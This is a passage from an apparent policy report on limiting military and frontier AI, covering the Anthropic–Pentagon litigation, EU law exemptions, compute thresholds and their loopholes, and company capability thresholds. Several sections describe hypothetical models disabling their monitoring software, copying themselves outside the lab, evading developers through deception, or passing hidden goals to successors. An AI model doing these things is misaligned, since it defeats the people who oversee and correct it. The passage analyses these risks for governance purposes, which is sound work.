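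The Pentagon's case was partly about who should make operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operations. By his account, its leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A military has good reason to object to needing a supplier's permission during a battle. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operational decisions.

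Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under one of the laws was invalid. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, finding that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree.

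The litigation has produced unusually good evidence of how hard it is to enforce a line based on use, though it concerns the penalties and won't settle whether the two uses ought to be off limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the company has no access to the scores and the software cannot intervene. If the company that built the model and signed the contract cannot tell how its customer uses it, a rival government would have a much harder time finding out.

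The dispute is weaker evidence that the United States would reject such limits in a treaty. Hegseth objected to a private company holding a veto, and a government that refuses limits from a supplier may still accept them in a treaty it negotiated itself. The "any lawful use" clause could even help, because a treaty prohibition that became American law would automatically narrow what every contract with that clause allows. The principle Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans take part in military decisions that use AI, is at least close to one of Anthropic's two restrictions. A treaty would not make compliance any easier to check.

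Judges in both courts also discussed whether Claude could be trusted. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both judges raised this as a reason to let the Pentagon avoid one supplier. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the same worry applies to whichever company replaces Anthropic.

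### Military exclusions in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI partly by its use. Companies that sell AI for hiring or medical care, for example, have duties that video game makers do not. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor, and whether or not the system was modified for that purpose.

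Legislators exempted military uses from the EU's AI Act partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble also cites public international law as the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The lack of any rules from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons weakens that argument.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act still covers it. If the police later borrow a military system, their use of it falls under the Act too.

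The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law.

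Suppose a European company sells the same general-purpose model to a hospital and a defence ministry. The Act covers the hospital's use. It also requires developers of the most capable models on the European market to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. The ministry benefits from that work because it has bought the same model. But the Act doesn't cover a version that the ministry adapts for purely military use, even if the ministry removes safeguards and connects the model to other systems. The duty to report incidents helps little if the developer can't see what happens on a military network, which was Anthropic's situation.

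The danger of losing control of a model is at least as great at the ministry as at the hospital. The two copies have the same parameters, so both would have any hidden tendency to act against instructions. The California court noted that a model is more likely to depart from its makers' goals when it acts with little or no supervision, and the Pentagon's 2025 contracts were for work of this kind. A military network may also give a model access to more dangerous equipment than a hospital network does.

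Military safeguards could make a particular deployment safer than a careless civilian one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it for operational use, and classified networks may be isolated from the internet, which would make it harder for a model to spread. But these safeguards depend on the army's own diligence, which a rival state has no way to verify if military use is exempt.

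### Weaponisation as intent and effect

Gupta and Reddie argue that the line should depend on what AI does in conflict, and that American policy has focused too much on model size. Ukraine's armed forces use modest hardware to run models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. A small model that helps a cheap drone destroy an expensive tank may change a war more than a huge model that drafts emails. *Mind the Gap* (2024) made a related argument, that one cannot judge a model's military capabilities by the amount of computing used to train it.

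Under their definition, AI is weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to produce certain effects, or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to produce them. The effects are physical, digital or psychological harm, an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and material help towards either. The intent clause separates a terrorist from a scientist who studies poisons with the same software. The capability clause lets regulators act before an attack without proving intent.

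A system counts as capable of a harm only if it can cause it immediately or with little further work. A model that can design a workable route to a nerve agent counts, whatever its developer intended, but a crop-monitoring model does not if it would need extensive retraining to recognise military targets.

Gupta and Reddie take this approach from the law of armed conflict, where a weapon's effects and use matter more than its material form. Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states review new weapons to check whether international law would prohibit their use. The approach suits targeting software well because a regulator could act against a dangerous drone system that runs on a cheap chip and leave a large but harmless model alone.

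The definition works less well for frontier AI. Gupta and Reddie count a system that can find and exploit unknown software flaws as weaponised, whatever its developer's intentions. Anthropic offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, but a model that is good at finding flaws can also help an attacker, so Mythos might well count as weaponised. They would exclude a large model in harmless use if there were no credible way to misuse it, but few of today's most capable models meet that condition, so the definition ends up classifying these models by their capability.

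The clause on asymmetric advantage creates a different problem for an agreement between rivals, because it covers relative gains, which states are least willing to give up. Gupta and Reddie apply it to intelligence analysis and logistics when these could change the outcome of a war. Suppose a ban on weaponised AI covered 80% of the advantage in the earlier example, where A = 10 and D = 4, but only 20% of the shared danger. A state that secretly broke the ban would gain 8 and suffer an expected loss of 0.8, so it would be strongly tempted to cheat.

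This does not count against the definition for its original purpose. Gupta and Reddie wrote about American security policy, including export controls, which governments use to deny their adversaries an advantage.

### Danger before any application exists

A laboratory might let a newly trained model write code, run experiments and manage some of the laboratory's computers before the model has any customers. The model could then start to work against its engineers' instructions, perhaps by disabling the software that monitors it or by copying itself to machines outside the company. It would have no military or civilian application at that point, so neither a treaty on autonomous weapons nor a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would apply.

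The intent clause would not apply either, because nobody meant any harm. The capability clause might, because a model that can break into other computers can cause digital harm. But Gupta and Reddie do not list loss of control among the harms, and they would require safety evidence from anyone who wants to "deploy or export" advanced capabilities. A laboratory that kept its model in-house would do neither, at least on a narrow reading of "deploy".

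European law has a similar gap. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, although a developer must notify the European Commission once it knows a model will pass a set amount of training compute. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

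How much this gap matters depends on when a model becomes dangerous. If the main danger came from giving models control of weapons or power grids, governments could wait for those applications and restrict them one by one. If a model could escape control during testing, the restriction would have to come earlier. Governments could add loss of control to the list of harms and require tests before a laboratory uses a model internally. They would then be regulating the model's capabilities, whether or not anyone had chosen a use for it.

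## Drawing the line by training compute

A rule that applies before anyone has chosen a use for a model must rely on something measurable during development. Training compute is the obvious candidate, because a company has to plan and pay for it in advance and can state it as a single number. The European Union, California and New York have all written compute thresholds into law, mainly to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Some proposed treaties would go further and ban all training above a certain amount of compute. A threshold used this way would have to be much more accurate, because a mistake would forbid a harmless model or permit a dangerous one.

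### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

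A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25, so this model falls just short, but training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold. A developer who wanted to avoid the rules could stop at 15 trillion and would probably lose very little capability.

The European Commission appears to use the same arithmetic. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the Commission's guidelines, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each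 token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Chips in a real training run are slower on average because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 A100s would need about twelve weeks to train the 100-billion-parameter model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, recommend that developers report the estimates from both methods, since a large gap between them may indicate a false declaration.

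Deciding which operations to count is harder. After pre-training, the main training run, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions or reason better. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, would leave this later training out because it typically added only about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on such training. They would count everything that directly adjusts the finished model's parameters.

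Developers can also enlarge an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and that neither the EU nor the US rules it studied accounted for the saving.

### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, compute above 10^23 FLOP helps to identify a general-purpose model, if the model can generate language, images or video. A model with about a billion parameters and a large dataset reaches that figure. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report incidents.

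A developer can contest the presumption. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line, which may be before training starts. It can argue at the same time that the model is an exception, citing actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't justify an exemption, because a model that refuses dangerous requests still has the underlying ability. The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the same category if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

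Because the test compares a model with the best models of the day, a model can leave the category without becoming safer. A company whose model would have led the field in 2023 could now argue that other models have overtaken it. Such a test makes sense for a regulator with limited staff who wants to study the newest systems, but less so for an agreement on loss of control, since a model that could escape its developers last year can still do so after a better one appears.

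The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to the National Law Review, the EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

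In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the line at 10^26 operations. Companies had to report models above it to the government, along with how they protected those models and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the line was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of applications, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. "Dual use" here meant having both beneficial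 and harmful uses, so a company with no military customers could still have built a dual-use model. The definition described the danger quite well but gave officials no quick way to recognise it, and the compute figure served as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write something better.

California took two attempts to pass a compute threshold. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that applied to models above 10^26 operations whose training cost more than $100 million. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but imposed lighter duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include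 a model evading its developer's control. These large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so SB 53 covers some of the period before release that the European rules largely miss.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and was due to take effect in January 2027.

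The number of models above each figure has grown quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the European market that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25, and a handful of others that probably were. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 at the end of that year, and none above 10^26. xAI's Grok 3 probably passed 10^26 in early 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. As of late 2026, there are probably dozens above 10^25 and fewer above 10^26. A precise count is difficult because most leading developers no longer say how much compute they use.

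### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to pick out the few models that deserve close examination. Their argument depends on a chain of correlations. More compute generally makes a model better at predicting text, models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. All these correlations are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

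They prefer compute because better measures are harder to obtain and usually become available later. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before training it, but a company can estimate the training compute from its plans. Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer might find a way to lower a model's benchmark score without changing its abilities, but training the same design with less compute produces a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 prices.

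A cloud company can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data, an advantage that matters especially to rival states. This eases the conflict between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described, although Daley's warning about what checking the size of a training run could reveal still applies.

Heim and Koessler want the consequences of crossing the line to depend on how accurate the measure is. A crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. It might also trigger a precaution like tighter security, which the company could drop if the model proved harmless. The company would use the test results to determine what further protection the model needed. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they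 begin a full risk assessment.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed threshold. Better data, better training methods and new designs can all improve a model without adding to its compute. Researchers have also been poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another figure. Hooker adds that scale already increases some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, in models far below either threshold.

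Much of the evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, although Falcon has more than 20 times as many parameters (180 billion versus 8 billion).

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the laws set their thresholds in operations, not parameters. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the formula Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 7.2 × 10^23, a ratio of about five to one. Hooker's point still holds, because a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered Falcon but not Llama, the stronger model.

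Hooker headed a research lab at Cohere, which builds language models and would have to comply with such rules. Cohere's briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), contrasts compute with thresholds that work well in other fields, such as low birth weight, where doctors have good evidence linking the measurement to the harm. Regulators have no comparable evidence of how much more dangerous a model becomes between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

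Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a filter can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute is often a poor proxy but points out that if companies above the threshold only have to register their models, a mistake leads only to some unnecessary paperwork, and the government learns who is building the largest models. Rules that prevented companies from deploying a model would require weighing the benefits and drawbacks much more carefully.

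This answers the complaint about harmless models above the line, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below it, which the filter doesn't flag. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, but this is only a partial remedy because it has to find out about them first.

The two camps have since moved closer together. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a fixed share of new models, combined with an index of several measures. In the 2025 study for the Commission, Heim and his co-authors agreed that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year, and using it only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. As of April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to an update.

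The reply that a false alarm only means paperwork is also weaker between rival governments. An American company that registers a model with its own government risks little. But if a treaty required foreign experts to test every model above the line, a rival would learn what even the safe models could do, including what they could do for the armed forces that use them.

### Compute caps in proposed treaties

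In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development, published a draft treaty with much lower thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the level in California's law.

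The effect on commercial AI would be severe. A company training on 15 trillion tokens could build a model with up to about 11 billion parameters, and the 100-billion-parameter model in the example would be at nine times the limit. In 2024 Heim and Koessler already classed models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as below the frontier. A ban on new training wouldn't by itself remove the models companies already sell, but companies couldn't replace those models with larger ones. Even the 3.8-billion-parameter model that the Commission uses as an example would need monitoring.

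A cap on training compute would restrict only some kinds of military AI. It would stop development of the general-purpose models that the Pentagon buys at the same point as their civilian versions, but the small models that guide drones would be far below the cap.

MIRI sets its line so low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and better methods keep reducing the amount required for a given ability. Heim and Koessler note that a line below the frontier gives a large margin of safety but is also the most likely to catch models that later prove harmless. That drawback is tolerable when the rule triggers a report, but under a ban, each of those harmless models is a product or military tool that a country has to do without.

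In the earlier example, with A = 10 and D = 4, a cap like this would cover nearly all of A and D, so a state that secretly broke it would gain almost 10 and lose almost 4. The cap therefore suits governments that share MIRI's view of the danger and so would want to stop anyway. Governments that think the danger is smaller would be tempted to cheat and would expect their rivals to be tempted too.

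Negotiators could set the cap just above the largest training runs of the day. States would give up little at first, because everything they already use would remain legal. But the cap would protect them only if the danger begins above that point, and they can't determine whether it does from the number of operations used in training.

### Dangerous small models and harmless large ones

Training compute mostly measures how much general learning has gone into a model, and a specialised system does not need most of that. The drone software that Gupta and Reddie describe has only millions of parameters. If such a model needs 10 billion operations to process an image and three times as many to train on one, training on 100 million images would take 3 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/300,000 of MIRI's cap. A single A100 chip could do this in less than a day.

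A compute line can't limit weapons of this kind, which is partly an advantage for an agreement on shared risks. A better targeting system mainly threatens the state it is aimed at, and armies would be reluctant to give it up. If the agreement restricted such systems, states would have a reason to reject it or cheat.

Biology is a more serious gap, because an engineered disease could spread to every country. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shape of proteins, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Lowering the general line enough to cover these tools would also cover a very large number of ordinary language models. The separate biological line in Order 14110 avoided this. By July 2024, researchers estimated that one model had crossed it.

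Heim and Koessler are unsure that even a separate line makes sense. Researchers have little evidence that biological models improve with compute as regularly as language models do, and data quality seems to matter more. A model trained on a small, carefully chosen set of viral genomes might be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on plant genomes. A great many laboratories could also afford to train a model above the line, and most of them would be doing medical or agricultural research.

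A large training run can also produce a harmless model. A weather model might use enormous amounts of compute to learn how air and water move, yet be unable to write a computer virus. EU guidance exempts models for weather forecasting, transcription or games from the general-purpose rules, even above 10^23 FLOP, if they can't perform a broad range of tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A treaty could copy this exemption, but counting operations would then no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to examine the model or at least its training data.

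A training compute threshold is therefore most useful for dangers that come from general ability. Loss of control is plausibly one of them, since a model would probably need to plan, write software and mislead people to evade its developers for long. Even for these dangers, training compute has become a less complete measure of what a model can do.

### Trading training for inference

A trained model often gives better results if it computes for longer before it answers. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best. This inference compute doesn't count towards training compute, so a developer can stay below the line and make up some of the difference in performance after training.

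Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute on each request can generally get the performance of a model trained with about 100 times as much compute. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

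For example, the model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train falls below the European line. But with 1,000 times the usual inference compute, it could perform like a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is nine times the Californian line.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) uses a similar exchange rate, with each tenfold increase in inference worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both estimates draw on the same 2023 analysis, which Villalobos co-wrote. Pistillo and Villalobos also caution that most of the experiments behind their estimates of compute savings were not designed to measure those savings. The limits they describe may already be out of date, since developers now train models to make good use of long reasoning. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute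 as the company's smallest reasoning model.

Cost discourages this for ordinary products. A company that serves millions of customers would rather pay once for training than pay 1,000 times more for every answer, and Pistillo and Villalobos think this may keep the problem small. But a government or laboratory may need only a few very good answers, and could use the extra compute to find a flaw in a rival's network or solve a hard step in designing the next model. Ord expects the first trouble to come from very large increases in compute on a small number of important tasks.

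Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. Ord sees a basic difficulty with any such rule. A training threshold applies to the model itself, so the model stays on the same side of the line whoever runs it. If inference counts too, a model crosses the line when one customer pays for more computing and drops back when the next customer doesn't. Enforcers would have to know how people were running the model, which is the same problem that made use hard to police.

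Ord suggests a lower line, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The rule would still apply to the model itself. But leading developers now train most of their models this way, so the change would come close to lowering the line for everyone. If crossing the line meant a ban, the change would also have much of the commercial cost of MIRI's cap.

So far the law has not followed the shift to inference. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. The compute thresholds in the California and New York laws, which the survey didn't include, also refer to training. Once a model's training takes it over the threshold, European developers must keep assessing its risks for as long as it is in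 use, but no amount of inference can take a model over the threshold.

Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring or restricting inference, such as having cloud companies record how customers use a model. Fifteen could build on technology that large providers already run commercially. None was adequate against a capable state running the model on its own computers.

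## Drawing the line by tested capability

Training compute is a stand-in for what a model can do. A more direct approach is to test the model and apply a rule once it reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. This can cover a small model that is dangerous without covering a huge one that is harmless. The leading AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies, mostly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Rival states would find it harder to agree on them, because several of the abilities that worry the companies are also ones a state would want for itself.

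### From threat to duty

People who write a capability threshold start with a threat, such as a biological attack by a group that couldn't make the weapon unaided. They then describe what a model would have to be able to do to make the attack likely, choose a test for that ability, and decide what the developer must do if the model has it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic has committed to maintain filters against dangerous requests, keep looking for ways around those filters, and protect the models from theft.

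Testers can't ask volunteers to make the weapon, but they could give, say, 100 biology graduates a harmless laboratory problem and let half of them use the model. If 5 of the 50 without the model succeed and 20 of the 50 with it do, the model has quadrupled the success rate. Someone still has to judge whether that counts as "significant" help, and whether success on the harmless problem predicts success with a real pathogen.

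Anthropic can sell a model that reaches this threshold as long as the safeguards work. Its original 2023 policy went further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it suggests that a strict capability threshold needs an agreement behind it.

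### How the companies' thresholds compare

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further precautions.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber | Automated AI research |
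|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (July 2026) | Helping people with basic training to make known types of weapon; replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one | No entry in its main table of thresholds | Replacing all its researchers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| **OpenAI** (April 2025) | High and Critical levels | High and Critical levels; at Critical, a model can attack many well-defended systems without human help | High and Critical levels, under the name "AI self-improvement" |
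| **Google DeepMind** (April 2026) | Critical levels, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons | Critical levels | Critical levels, in the same part of the framework as misaligned AI |

The companies agree most closely on biology. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is met if a team with millions of dollars could use a model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

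The companies agree less on cyber. A treaty that copied Anthropic's table would omit an ability that OpenAI considers potentially critical. They also measure different things. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability describes what one model can do. Half of Anthropic's definition for automated research describes how fast a company is progressing, which can't be established by testing a single model.

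OpenAI defines each category by both its benefits and its dangers, such as cures and weapons in biology. This is dual use in the sense of beneficial and harmful uses, and it explains why the companies respond to dangerous abilities with safeguards and rarely try to remove the abilities. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology or cyber requires security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about models rated Critical.

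A company can also reword its thresholds whenever it likes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this quickly, but a government that had made concessions in exchange for a threshold would want a say in any new wording.

### One flaw, two uses

A test of a model's cyber ability can reveal little about the model's purpose. Suppose a web server doesn't check the length of incoming messages, so an overlong message overwrites part of its memory. To find this flaw, a model has to read the code, notice the missing check and test it by sending a long message. The server's maintainers need to know about the flaw to fix it. An attacker also needs to know about it, and then has to write a message that makes the server run the attacker's commands. Even writing that message has a defensive use, because a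 working attack shows maintainers that the flaw is serious.

Developers often test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The skill that earns a high score makes a model more useful both to a hospital's security staff and to a criminal who wants to hold the hospital to ransom.

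Many more security flaws have since become known. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) puts the number recorded by mid-November at more than 100,000, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, doubling the number of flaws raises the number exploited from about 700 to about 1,400.

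Repairs are harder to speed up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although maintainers may have fixed others that the ledger doesn't yet mark. Until a flaw is fixed, anyone with a similar model may find it too.

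### Restricting the strongest cyber models

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only a general goal.

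OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company also monitored its models more closely, which took compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI accepted these restrictions, delays and extra computing because of a preliminary test result.

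Companies can also set different limits for different customers. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, for instance, include exemptions for trusted users, who can get answers that its filters would otherwise block. A company could similarly give a bank's security team answers that it withholds from an anonymous customer.

Sorting customers keeps dangerous tools away from some criminals, but it does little to restrain rival governments because each will be a trusted user of its own country's models. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, for example, permitted offensive cyber operations. A government with the best model could repair its own networks first and keep the remaining flaws for use against its rivals. This gain is almost purely relative, since the flaws lose much of their value once the other side finds them too.

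Even if negotiators want to leave cyber out of an agreement and concentrate on loss of control, they may find the two hard to separate, because a model trying to escape its developers would probably have to break through some kind of computer security. The skill that an intelligence agency wants for attacking foreign networks could help a model get out of its laboratory. OpenAI's new restrictions in August also followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research runs where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.

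### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and improve other AI systems. It is harder to handle than cyber capabilities because the advantage and the danger both come from speed. A laboratory whose models do most of its research can pull ahead of its rivals, but its staff have less time to understand each model before it helps build the next one. If a model had learned to pursue goals of its own, it could also pass them on to its successors.

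The companies are open about how much they expect to gain. Anthropic's threshold covers research that could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", with weapons development and AI itself among its examples. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as a plan to have AI build better AI and a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals. Yet in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

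Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. This second criterion also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to bring even faster progress.

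If computing power grows at its usual pace, doubling the rate of progress requires methods to improve at more than twice their usual rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would mean an 81-fold gain. If computing power only triples that year, methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3).

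Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour it takes to triple the pace of research with the same computing power. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, the square of three. Cotra suggests that the real figure is now around ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

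Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain. It depends on a simple model of research, though Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up from using internal models. Such self-reports deserve some caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of problems such as sample size and question framing.

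### METR's assessment of Anthropic

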